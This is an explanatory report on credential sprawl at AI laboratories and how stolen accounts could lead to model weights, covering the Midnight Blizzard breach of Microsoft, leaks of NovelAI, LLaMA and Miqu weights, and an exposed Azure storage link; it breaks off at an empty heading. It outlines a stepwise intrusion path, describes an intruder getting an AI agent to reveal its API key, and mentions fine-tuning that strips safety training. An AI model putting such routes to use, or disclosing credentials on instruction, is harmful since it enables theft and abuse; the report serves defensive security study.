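# Credential sprawl in AI laboratories' test, sandbox and contractor systems, and the risk to model weights

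## How an account on a test system can lead to model weights

Credential sprawl is the build-up of passwords, keys and other credentials that nobody in an organisation fully tracks. Many go unused, several people may share one, and some stay valid for years or give far more access than their holders need. Software companies of all kinds have this problem, but it carries an extra risk at AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models. This is because a laboratory's main asset is a set of files containing its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and can run them can use the model without the developer's monitoring or limits.

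Weights attract thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated half a cent or less for such a model to process about 750 words. RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights, one group of which involves abusing other people's credentials. A stolen credential can be "the full attack", in RAND's words, or a "stepping stone" to something better protected.

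### Credentials, tokens and permissions

Suppose a woman keeps her family photographs with an online storage service and wants a printing company to make an album. She logs in to the service with her password, a credential that proves her identity, and gives the printing company's app permission to read her pictures but not delete them. The service issues the app a token, a string of characters that carries this permission, and the app presents it whenever it fetches a picture. The app never receives her password. Each night, a program at the printing company collects the day's orders. Because no person operates the program, it logs in through a service account (also called a non-human identity), using a secret stored on the company's server.

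The album arrives and she forgets about the app. Unless the token expires or she withdraws it, the app can still read her photographs a year later, and so can anyone who breaks into the printing company and copies the token. If she had granted access to everything she stores, the token would be over-privileged, and the thief could read her tax returns too.

Authentication confirms that a person or program is who it claims to be, and authorisation determines what that identity may do. Vachon's *Test Accounts* (2024) states the usual rule for authorisation, least privilege, which is that a user should have only the authority needed to do the job. This rule matters most after a credential is stolen, because the thief can pass authentication as the rightful holder, and the account's permissions then limit the damage.

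### Why laboratories accumulate credentials

Vachon, who runs infrastructure at the financial data company Bloomberg, describes how sprawl begins in an ordinary engineering team. Somebody creates a test account and writes the password on a whiteboard or puts it in a shared password manager. Soon nobody knows who is using the account or what it can do. When the last developer who needed it moves to another job, the orphaned account still works.

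Self-service makes this faster. At the software company GitLab, which is not an AI laboratory but documents its practice unusually openly, any employee can create a personal cloud account for tests and demonstrations in two to five minutes. According to *Sandbox Cloud Realm*, a page in GitLab's public handbook, the employee gets administrator rights inside a new Amazon account. In February 2026 GitLab cleaned up 263 accounts that had belonged to departed staff, saving more than $600,000 a year in cloud bills. Administrator rights in one sandbox do not give access to the company's production systems, so these accounts did not each expose customer data. They do show how many accounts can remain after their owners leave, even at a company that was trying to track them.

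AI researchers have the same habits and some of their own. They need access to a model's weights to train or study it, so the weights must be on research machines. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* acknowledges that this makes both the research infrastructure and the credentials for it potential targets. Researchers also run many short experiments, each of which may need its own storage, data and keys. OpenAI's safeguards include an internal tool that gives researchers narrow, temporary permissions, according to *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* in the trade publication Maginative.

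Evaluation runs are short too. Before releasing a model, a laboratory may invite outside specialists to test it for dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Even a week's work needs a full set of accounts. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the evaluation organisation gives each non-public model an animal codename, makes a private copy of its evaluation code for the people on that project, and lets only those people generate or read the model's answers. These measures protect confidential information, but they also create new permissions with every model, which someone has to remove afterwards. METR does so through routine procedures, with periodic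 access reviews as a backstop.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, create and use credentials faster than people do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the typical result as a short-lived project with a permanent credential. In the survey it is based on, more than 16% of organisations did not track the creation of new AI-related identities, and 24% took more than a day to replace or cancel a credential after a possible exposure. Oasis Security, a security vendor, commissioned the survey, which covered organisations in general, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular laboratory.

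Even a laboratory that manages its own accounts carefully can lose track of contractors' accounts. It knows when its own employees resign, but it may not hear that a supplier's employee has resigned or that two of the supplier's staff share a login.

### What a thief can take

News reports of a "breach" at an AI company can mean very different losses, and five kinds of asset are worth keeping apart:

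- business records and messages, such as contracts, customer lists and internal chat;
- code, including the software that trains and runs models;
- training or evaluation data, including test questions and transcripts of a model's answers;
- model access, the ability to send a model requests and read its answers;
- the weights themselves.

The order is not a ranking of value. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a laboratory can gather its weights on a few secured servers, while its research ideas are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief who reads a research team's messages may therefore learn something worth years of work without opening a weight file, and may also find a password.

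A system can hold assets that its owner doesn't know are there. In May 2026 METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but it also held some data from sensitive ones. An outside researcher reported the flaw. METR (2026) found that attackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but found no indication that they had discovered the flaw or read any non-public data.

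### Four ways to give an outsider a model

The debate over how much access evaluators should have usually concerns the quality of their work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access to a system's inner workings allows far more scrutiny than black-box access, where an auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs. For security, it is more useful to ask where the weights are held while an outside evaluator works.

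In the simplest arrangement, the weights stay with the developer. The outsider sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers return the answers. A stolen API key lets the thief use the model, as happened in METR's other incident of 2026. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented cloud machine, behind a web app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An intruder found the site, instructed an agent to reveal its API key, and used about $600,000 worth of model time over three weeks. METR had received the credits free and could not cap spending on the key, so it had no bill or spending limit to alert it. The key gave access only to public models. METR classes keys to unreleased models, hidden reasoning or models without their usual safeguards as more sensitive, and the theft of one of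 those would have been more serious regardless of how much model time the thief used.

Answers from an API can still reveal something about the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers inferred details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. A thief could also collect answers in bulk and train an imitation on them, which is called distillation. RAND describes a case in which stolen employee credentials would help with distillation by letting the thief reset the limits on a customer's queries. The thief would get a partial reconstruction of the model or a copy of its behaviour, but not the original weight files.

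With hosted fine-tuning, the outsider uploads examples and the developer's servers train a modified version of the model on them. The weights still do not leave those servers. A thief with this credential may be able to query the modified versions and create new ones, and fine-tuning can remove safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that did this to a closed model through its fine-tuning API. Any uploaded data the account can access is also at risk.

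Some research requires a login on a machine that has the weights mounted, meaning that programs on that machine can read the weight files as though they were on its own disk. If a stolen account can read the files directly, the thief needs only a way to copy them out. If the account can only start a program that reads them on its behalf, the thief must first gain further permissions. The machine may belong to an organization other than the developer. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes OpenAI's agreement to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer shared by three American nuclear weapons laboratories, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 was running there on a classified network. Running a model requires loading its weights into the memory of the computer's chips, so in such arrangements the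 host's administrator accounts matter as well as the developer's.

Finally, the developer can hand over a copy of the weights, which the recipient then stores. Anyone with a credential for that storage, and the decryption key if there is one, can obtain the weights without having to get past any defenses on the developer's own network.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 study of third-party assessment, reports that outside access is often limited to black-box APIs and depends on the developer's discretion. Most evaluators' credentials therefore probably only let them query a model, not reach its weights.

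### From the credential to the weights

An intruder who starts with an ordinary test account has a longer way to go:

1. The intruder obtains a credential, by tricking an employee, guessing a weak password or finding a key that someone left in a file.
2. The intruder logs in. The credential must still be valid, and the system must accept it from the intruder's machine. Multi-factor authentication, which demands a second proof besides the password, can stop the attempt here. An API key usually needs no second proof.
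3. The intruder gains further permissions, by exploiting a flaw in the software or by finding a more powerful credential on the system.
4. The intruder moves to other systems, which security engineers call lateral movement. In the breach of the American retailer Target, for example, attackers first broke into a heating and ventilation supplier and then used the supplier's access to Target's network.
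5. The intruder reaches a place that holds weights. There may be several. RAND counts five environments in which models need protection: training, research, internal use, the public API and installations at other organisations. It also warns of stray copies, such as intermediate versions left over from training, or a duplicate that a researcher meant to keep for a day.
6. The intruder reads the weights in usable form. If the files are encrypted, this takes the key as well. The intruder also needs to know the model's architecture, although RAND thinks the structure of the weights might reveal it.
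7. The intruder copies the weights out. The files of a frontier model can run to terabytes, which gives the defenders a chance to notice or throttle the transfer.

Intruders do not always need every step. A login on a machine with the weights mounted lets them skip most of the steps, and a misconfigured storage bucket may let them skip nearly all of them. An attack that stops partway can still do harm, because the systems along the way hold messages, code and data.

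Two cases in RAND's and METR's accounts show that the danger of a minor system depends on which other credentials are on it. Hackers who attacked the Sands casino company broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials from it, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. The intruder at METR also took over a minor machine and installed a login key in order to return. But that machine belonged to a researcher without access to sensitive models or data, and METR's investigation found no compromise beyond the one API key.

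### What 500 credentials add up to

A laboratory with many credentials can be likely to have at least one compromised, while the risk to its model weights is much lower. If it has 500 credentials, each with an independent 0.5% chance of compromise in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If only five of the 500 have a path to the weights, the chance that at least one of those five is compromised is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, and the thief would still have to complete the remaining steps to reach the weights.

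These rates are invented, so the 2.5% should not reassure any laboratory. The count of five is the weakest assumption. If ten other credentials open machines on which one of the five is stored, as happened at the Sands, then fifteen credentials can lead to the weights and the figure rises to about 7%.

It is also unrealistic to assume that credentials are compromised independently. One phishing campaign can catch a whole team, and one breached password manager can expose every credential in it. In the extreme case, all 500 credentials sit in a single password manager with a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach. On average, the laboratory would then lose all 500 at once, including the five that lead to the weights, in one year out of 200, and lose none in the other 199.

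## Microsoft's forgotten test tenant, 2023–2024

In late November 2023, a group of hackers began breaking into Microsoft through an old account on a test system. The intrusion is one of the better-documented cases of its kind at a large technology company. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and other security companies track it as APT29 or Cozy Bear. The American and British governments identify it as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group reached the email of Microsoft's senior leadership, and by March 2024 it had used what it found in the emails to get into some of the company's source code.

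Most public information about the breach comes from Microsoft, which published three blog posts between January and March 2024 and made two filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive about the stolen emails that April, but CISA also relied on Microsoft for much of its information.

### Tenants and OAuth applications

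A company that uses Microsoft's cloud software has at least one tenant, a separate area in the cloud with its own users, applications and security settings. Many companies have several. One might hold the staff's mail and documents, and another might let engineers try things out without disturbing anybody. An account in the engineers' tenant has no rights in the staff's tenant unless somebody grants them.

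The printing company's app in the earlier example would typically get its token through OAuth, an open standard for giving applications access to data. An OAuth application is a program registered to use OAuth. A company administrator can give it access to everyone's data at once. It then logs in with its own secret, as a service account does, with no person present to give a second proof of identity.

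An application can also have its home in one tenant and permissions in another. Software suppliers depend on this to register a product once and have thousands of customers approve it. The supplier's tenant holds the application's secrets, and each customer's tenant records what the application may do there. Anyone who takes over the application in its home tenant can therefore do whatever the other tenants have allowed it to do.

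### From a guessed password to the executives' mail

Midnight Blizzard got in by password spraying, as Microsoft (2024) explained in a technical post on 25 January. In a spray, the attacker tries a few very common passwords on many accounts, because trying thousands on one account will usually lock it. Midnight Blizzard took further care by choosing a limited number of accounts, making few attempts, and sending its traffic through residential proxies, which are internet addresses that ordinary households also use. These addresses changed so often that a list of suspicious ones would have been little help to the defenders.

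One of the guesses worked on an account without multi-factor authentication in what Microsoft called a "legacy, non-production test tenant". Microsoft did not say in any of its three posts how old the tenant was or why it still existed.

The intruders used this account to find a legacy test application that had "elevated access" to Microsoft's corporate environment, and they took it over. Microsoft did not explain how they took over the application. A common method is to add a new secret to the application, which lets the intruder log in as the application from then on.

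The intruders then created more OAuth applications and a new user account, and used the account to approve those applications in the corporate environment. They used the old test application to give the new ones the full_access_as_app role in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. This role lets an application open people's mailboxes. The intruders used the new applications to log in to Exchange Online and began collecting mail.

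Microsoft points out that intruders with their own OAuth applications can keep their access even after they lose the account they started with. This may explain why these intruders created new applications when they already controlled a powerful one. If an administrator had noticed the odd login and disabled the test account at this stage, the new applications would probably have kept working.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. Its investigators identified the activity in the logs of Exchange Web Services, an interface through which programs read mail, using what they already knew about the group's habits. The evidence that Microsoft describes therefore comes from the last stage of the attack. The login, the new user account and the new role would normally leave records as well, but Microsoft mentions no earlier alarm. According to Microsoft's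 *Form 8-K* (2024), it removed the intruders' access to the mailboxes on or about 13 January.

### Mail, secrets and source code

Microsoft (2024) disclosed the attack on 19 January and reported that the intruders had entered "a very small percentage" of its corporate mail accounts and taken some messages and attached documents. The percentage is a poor guide to the damage, because the accounts belonged to members of the senior leadership team and to employees in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. The intruders, who worked for a Russian intelligence service, were at first looking for what Microsoft knew about their group.

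The mail also contained credentials, including secrets that customers and Microsoft had sent each other, and Midnight Blizzard began trying to use them. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen mail to reach some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. It also reported that some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, had grown as much as tenfold in February from an already high level in January. Microsoft's *Form 8-K/A* (2024), an amended filing made the same day, states more cautiously that the group had used the information "to gain, or attempt to gain" access, and adds that more unauthorised access might follow. Neither document names the repositories.

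This second stage makes the case more serious than a theft of correspondence. An intruder who finds a password in a mailbox can use it to go after another valuable asset, starting with a better credential than the one that opened the test tenant. Removing the intruders from the mailboxes in January did not end the attack, because they kept copies of what they had read. Microsoft and its customers still had to find and replace every secret in the stolen messages.

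CISA ordered American government agencies to respond to the theft of their correspondence with Microsoft, which *ED 24-02* called "a grave and unacceptable risk". It sent them the directive on 2 April and made it public on 11 April. Agencies that knew or suspected that the intruders had one of their tokens, passwords or API keys had to deal with it immediately. By 30 April they also had to reset credentials in the associated applications, switch off any of those applications they no longer used, and check the logs for signs of misuse. All agencies whose mail Microsoft had identified as stolen had until the same date to work out what the messages contained. CISA could give orders only to civilian federal agencies, but it warned that the theft might have affected other organisations (CISA, 2024).

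CISA wrote that the intruders were using the stolen details to get into customers' systems, or trying to. In March, Microsoft had found no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosts were compromised. Both can be true, because an intruder could use a password that a customer had sent by email to get into that customer's account without breaking into Microsoft's service.

This was an attack on corporate mail, and neither Microsoft nor CISA reported any theft of AI model weights. Microsoft's statement of 19 January said there was no evidence of access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems". Seven weeks later the part about source code was out of date. In its March update Microsoft repeated the assurance for customer-facing systems but did not mention AI systems again. That is no reason to think that the intruders reached any weights. It does mean that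 the assurance about AI systems dates from the first week of an investigation that later found more. (Microsoft's accidental exposure of an AI research team's storage, which became public in 2023, was a separate lapse.)

### Why the test label gave no protection

The test tenant was dangerous because it contained an application that had permissions in Microsoft's corporate tenant. Once the intruders controlled that application, they could use those permissions even though they had started with only a test account. Engineers tend to treat test systems as low-risk because no customers depend on them and they hold little real data. Both may well have been true of this tenant, and Microsoft did not report the loss of anything stored there.

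A review of the test tenant alone could easily have missed this, because the reviewer would have seen little more than an old account and an old application. The permission that mattered applied in the corporate tenant, so a more useful check starts there by listing every outside application that can act in that tenant and who controls each one.

The intruders used leftover settings and permissions and did not need a flaw in Microsoft's software. Any one of several fairly ordinary changes would have interrupted the attack.

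Either requiring multi-factor authentication or deleting the account would have prevented anyone from logging in to it with only a guessed password. Microsoft wrote that if the same team set up the tenant today, company policy would ensure that it had multi-factor authentication. But a policy for new tenants doesn't protect an old one until someone applies it there.

Removing the test application's permissions in the corporate tenant was probably the best opportunity to stop the intruders, because it would have worked however they had got into the test tenant. Removing only some of the permissions might also have been enough. The application could give roles to other applications, which made it almost as powerful as an administrator, and it is hard to see why a disused test program would need that power. Microsoft now advises its customers to look more closely at any privilege that belongs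 to an unknown identity or to one no longer in use.

Microsoft's monitoring product Sentinel has a rule that flags when an application is granted the mail role full_access_as_app. If someone had acted quickly on such an alert, the intruders would have had access to the mail for hours or days instead of weeks.

Keeping credentials out of email would have denied the intruders the secrets they tried in February and March, but it would not have protected the executives' messages.

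Microsoft also advises companies to limit each application to the mailboxes it needs. That is sensible for legitimate applications, but it would have helped less here because the intruders created the applications themselves and chose the role.

None of these changes alone would necessarily have kept Midnight Blizzard out of Microsoft. The group was patient and had the resources of a state, and it might have found another forgotten account. But that account would also have had to lead to the corporate tenant, and such accounts are presumably much rarer than weak passwords.

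### The clean-up

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, the same month that the intrusion began. The programme responded to earlier incidents, including one in which a Chinese group forged access tokens to break into government customers' accounts. After discovering the intrusion in January 2024, Microsoft promised to apply its current security standards to its old systems immediately, even where this disrupted the business. A critical report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board led Microsoft to expand the programme, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft shares progress on Secure Future Initiative* (2024).

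That article gives the first count of what Microsoft removed. Later counts come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025), the company's online summary of its November 2025 report, and *Securing our future* (July 2026).

| Report | Unused tenants removed | Unused applications removed | Isolation of credentials across boundaries | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
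| September 2024 | almost 6 million | 730,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 6.3 million in total | – | about 94% | 92% of employee productivity accounts |
| November 2025 | a further 560,000 | 83,000 | about 98% | 99.6% of users and devices |
| July 2026 | – | 1.4 million | 98.7% | 99.97% of user/device pairs |

If the 560,000 tenants in the November report come on top of the April total, Microsoft had removed nearly 6.9 million tenants by November. The application counts are harder to add up because Microsoft did not specify in its July post whether 1.4 million is a running total. The multi-factor authentication percentages cover slightly different groups, so the rise from 92% to 99.97% is only a rough trend. Microsoft reported all these figures itself.

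The number of tenants removed mainly shows how large the sprawl had become, not how many of those tenants gave access to anything important. The isolation figures are more relevant, because Microsoft describes that work as closing paths by which a credential from one tenant could let an intruder into another. The 98.7% figure leaves 1.3% still to do, and without the total number of credentials, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether that means dozens or thousands.

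Microsoft's programme to reduce applications' privileges most closely matches the weakness of 2023. In November 2025, nearly two years after the attack, Microsoft reported that the programme was 78% complete and had moved thousands of applications to narrower permissions. The work was unfinished even though the company had the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time on security.

Microsoft has also tried to stop the sprawl from coming back. It automatically registers new tenants in its system for security emergencies, and it has set up a separate group of tenants with strict access controls for tests, demonstrations and work with partners. Microsoft says in an overview that it wants tenants to have "no implicit trust between them", so that a break-in at one doesn't spread to the others. In *Operationalizing security*, a summary of interviews with people who run the programme, Microsoft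 concedes that clearing out unused tenants is difficult and that preventing the same risks from quietly building up again is harder.

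## Model weights that have leaked: NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Midnight Blizzard is not known to have taken any model weights from Microsoft, but weights have leaked from other companies. An image model from NovelAI, a small American company, leaked in October 2022 after somebody broke into the company's code repositories. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared on an anonymous forum in March 2023, days after Meta began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a language model called Miqu, which turned out to be a copy that the French company Mistral had made for its customers.

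Only the NovelAI leak is known to have involved a break-in. Meta and Mistral had already given copies of the LLaMA and Miqu weights to outsiders, so nobody had to get into either company's systems to obtain them.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI, which sells subscriptions to an AI story-writing service, launched an image generator on 3 October 2022 that was unusually good at anime. The company was breached on 6 October. According to Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan’s anime community* (2022), NovelAI had to pause the service for emergency maintenance because of heavy traffic and "a hacking incident".

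NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, confirmed that it had lost its model as well as code when it asked the code-sharing website GitHub to take down copies. GitHub (2022) added the copyright complaint to a public archive on 30 November. In it, Anlatan accused a user of distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The user's page linked to the leaked files and contained a copy of Anlatan's server software. Anlatan also listed 23 forks, which are copies of the page made by other users.

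Anlatan apparently also complained to Google, on 12 November, about "leaked checkpoint" files. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so this wording is more explicit than that of the GitHub complaint. But the evidence for it is weaker, because it comes from *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a thread on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, where a pseudonymous user pasted the text and others dismissed the user as a spammer. The same user claimed that another image model, Anything V3, infringed Anlatan's copyright, but Anlatan does not mention that model in the pasted complaints.

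Anlatan did not explain in any of these complaints how the intruder got into the repositories. The intruder could have used a stolen credential or exploited a software flaw. Anlatan told GitHub that the server software came from a private repository, but did not say where it had kept the weights. They may have been in the same repository, or in separate storage that the intruder opened with something found in the code.

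The model was the company's newest product, but NovelAI had based it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model that anybody could already download. The intruder therefore gained mostly NovelAI's extra training on anime. The model was also small, and the GitHub page advertised a version for graphics cards with little memory, so people could run it on ordinary home computers.

NovelAI eventually released the weights itself, for research and personal use. The download page, NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*, includes a licence file that dates from 20 August, apparently 2024. By then the company was selling newer models, and it has since removed this one from its service, according to its *Image Generation Models*.

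### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in late February 2023. The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Companies such as OpenAI and Google kept their newest models on their own servers. Meta let researchers apply for LLaMA's weights and approved applicants case by case, CyberScoop reported. An approved researcher could download the files and run the model without further involvement from Meta.

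On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a torrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it on to others, so the owner can't stop the sharing by getting a single server switched off. Somebody also asked Meta, on its GitHub page, to add the torrent link there. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the four models together take up about 236 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

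Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it. A spokesperson said that Meta shares models with researchers "to help us evaluate and improve those models", in a statement that Boughedda also reported for Investing.com. The company did not name a leaker. Futurism inferred that it was most likely someone to whom Meta had given early access, which seems reasonable, since those people had the files. But someone could also have obtained the files without breaking into Meta, by stealing them from an approved researcher's computer or applying for access under a false identity.

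Vice called the LLaMA leak the first of a major technology firm's proprietary model. NovelAI's model had leaked earlier, but NovelAI was not a major firm. Stable Diffusion may have leaked even before that, appearing on 4chan around 17 August 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. Its developer released it publicly five days later, so with an early leak the company would have lost a few days of control.

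LLaMA was a capable model but not the strongest of its time. Futurism described it as a rival to GPT-3, which dated from 2020, and OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 later in March. The leak still led two American senators to question Meta that June. In the *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023), they asked how Meta had assessed the risks of the release, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model.

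### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that users noticed the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and that one machine-learning scientist wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights with less precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware with some loss of quality. Others suspected that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, because the company was known for releasing models without announcement.

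In a post that TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. To start work quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. The main part of the training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

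Mensch is a good source for how the leak happened, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing story about a customer. His description of the model as old deserves slightly more caution, because it plays down the loss and suggests that Mistral has something better. He did not name the customer or explain how he traced the leak, though the watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its model, may have helped.

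According to The Decoder, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly released model, in most of users' early tests, and on one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. Headlines about a leaked model "nearing" GPT-4 overstated the evidence, which was one benchmark and a few days of testing by enthusiasts. But the model was clearly useful, and somebody soon converted the compressed files back into a format suited to further training.

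Mistral does not seem to have fought the leak. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article.

### Three routes to the public

| Model | Who had the weights | What the company confirmed | What others inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | NovelAI | People were distributing its model and code without permission | Other image models derive from the leaked weights |
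| LLaMA | Meta and the researchers it approved | Meta had shared the model with researchers; it did not deny the leak | An approved recipient leaked it |
| Miqu | Mistral and a few selected customers | A customer's employee leaked a quantised copy | Mistral leaked it deliberately (Mensch contradicted this) |

After breaking in, NovelAI's intruder still had to reach the weights and copy them out, though on a much smaller network than Microsoft's. A researcher with access to LLaMA or an employee of Mistral's customer already had a readable copy of the weights and only had to upload it. The upload would run over a network that Meta or Mistral did not control, so a limit on outgoing data at either company could not have slowed it.

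Meta's route was risky because so many people received the weights. Suppose a company sends its weights to 1,000 researchers and each has one chance in 1,000 of leaking them, through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Meta's real numbers may have been quite different, but small individual risks add up across many recipients, so vetting each person carefully isn't enough. Mistral dealt with only a few customers, and its model still leaked through an employee of one of them. Mistral had chosen the company, but may never have met the employee.

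Both companies could have kept the weights on their own servers and let outsiders send requests through an API. That would have prevented these leaks. But Meta said it shared LLaMA so that researchers could study it, and they could not have studied it as closely through an API. Mensch gave no comparable reason for letting a customer have the files.

Giving each recipient a copy with a different watermark makes a leak easier to trace and may discourage some people from leaking, but it doesn't get the weights back. Anlatan's complaints didn't get them back either. On GitHub alone, it had to report one user twice and pursue 23 copies of a single page.

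### No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model

As of early October 2026, no one has publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a closed frontier model, meaning a model that is among the most capable of its day and whose developer keeps the weights to itself. The three leaked models don't qualify because NovelAI's was a specialised version of a public model, Meta had handed out LLaMA to outsiders, and Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's open weights.

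News reports also use the word "theft" for distillation, in which a competitor extracts a model's abilities without getting its weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies did this to its model Claude through networks of accounts. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same thing in September, according to OffSeq's *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models* (2026). The OECD entry also describes a real leak from Anthropic, which accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, but the entry does not mention weights.

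### What the public record would miss

Someone who copies a weight file leaves the original in place, and the model goes on answering its users as before. The developer can discover the theft only from traces such as a strange login or a large transfer, and only if it recorded them and someone looks. Microsoft took six or seven weeks to notice intruders who were reading its executives' email. A thief who copied the weights once and never came back would give defenders fewer chances to detect the theft.

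A developer that does discover a theft may prefer to keep it quiet, because publicity could alarm customers and investors, tip off the thief, or hinder a police investigation. Even when anyone could download Meta's weights from a public link, the company told reporters only that it stood by its way of sharing models. A company whose weights had been secretly sold to a single buyer would be under much less pressure to comment.

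The known cases are also a biased sample. The public learned about LLaMA and Miqu because somebody posted the files where thousands of people could see them, and NovelAI's complaints followed from similar publicity. A foreign intelligence service or a competitor would have every reason to keep a theft secret. Leaks by people who want an audience are therefore more likely to be recorded than thefts by spies, who worry the laboratories more.

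The lack of a confirmed theft is some evidence that none has happened, but its strength depends almost entirely on how likely the public would be to hear of one, which nobody knows. As a made-up example, suppose somebody starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a thief has already taken a closed frontier model's weights. If they think the public would learn of 30% of such thefts, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 15% (0.2 × 0.7, divided by 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8). If they think the public would learn of 90%, their estimate should fall to about 2%.

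There are some reasons to put that rate above zero. A thief who offers a stolen model to the public may expose the theft, because a copy behaves like the original. Users connected Miqu with Mistral within days, partly from the format of its prompts. The American agencies were also willing to name Chinese companies over distillation, so they might do the same over stolen weights, unless doing so would reveal how they knew. But outside testers can't recognise a stolen model if the thief runs it only on private machines.

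## AI companies' access keys found in public code

Outsiders can rarely tell whether somebody has stolen a model, but they can look for credentials that would help a thief. Employees of AI companies sometimes publish these by accident, usually on GitHub. A developer writes a program that needs a key, leaves the key in the code or in a settings file next to it, and uploads the whole folder. Security companies and criminals constantly search GitHub for such keys.

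Most of the publicly documented keys let a stranger use a model or run up a bill. A few gave access to places where companies stored private models, and at least one of those keys could be used to download a model's files.

### A download link valid until 2051

In June 2023, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz were scanning the internet for badly configured storage when they found a GitHub page where Microsoft's AI research division offered free code and models for image recognition. Visitors could download the models from an address in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The same address also gave access to 38 terabytes of private data, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, published that September.

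The address included a shared access signature, or SAS token. To create one, the owner of an Azure storage account chooses what the link will cover (one file, a group of files or the whole account), what the recipient may do with the files, and when the link expires. The owner's browser uses the account's secret key to compute a signature from these choices and puts both in the web address. When someone opens the link, Azure checks that the signature matches and lets them in without a password. The recipient can't extend the expiry date by editing the address, because the signature would no longer match.

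Since the browser does the signing, Azure keeps no list of the links that exist. An administrator who looked at the researchers' account would have seen ordinary private storage. Cancelling a link of this type is awkward too, because the administrator has to replace the account key, and that cancels every other link signed with it. (Azure also offers types of link that are easier to withdraw.)

The researchers' link gave full control of the whole account, so anyone who had it could read, change or delete files. They first put it on GitHub in July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended it by thirty years. Microsoft (2023) recommends that such links last an hour or less.

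The private data included backups of two employees' work computers. Wiz found that the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. Microsoft described the two as former employees and concluded that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. The conclusion about internal services is hard to reconcile with the passwords in the backups unless those passwords had stopped working, and Microsoft did not say whether they had.

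The link had been on GitHub for almost three years when Wiz reported it, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft's own scanner had also detected the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Neither company reported that anyone else had used the link. However, Wiz notes that Azure logs such use only if the account's owner has turned on logging, and Microsoft did not say whether it had done so.

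The link gave access to model weights, but the ones Wiz described were image models that Microsoft was already giving away. The more serious danger was that an intruder could replace them. The files were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an intruder could have hidden malicious code in a file that researchers would then download from a page they trusted.

### Two xAI keys in 2025

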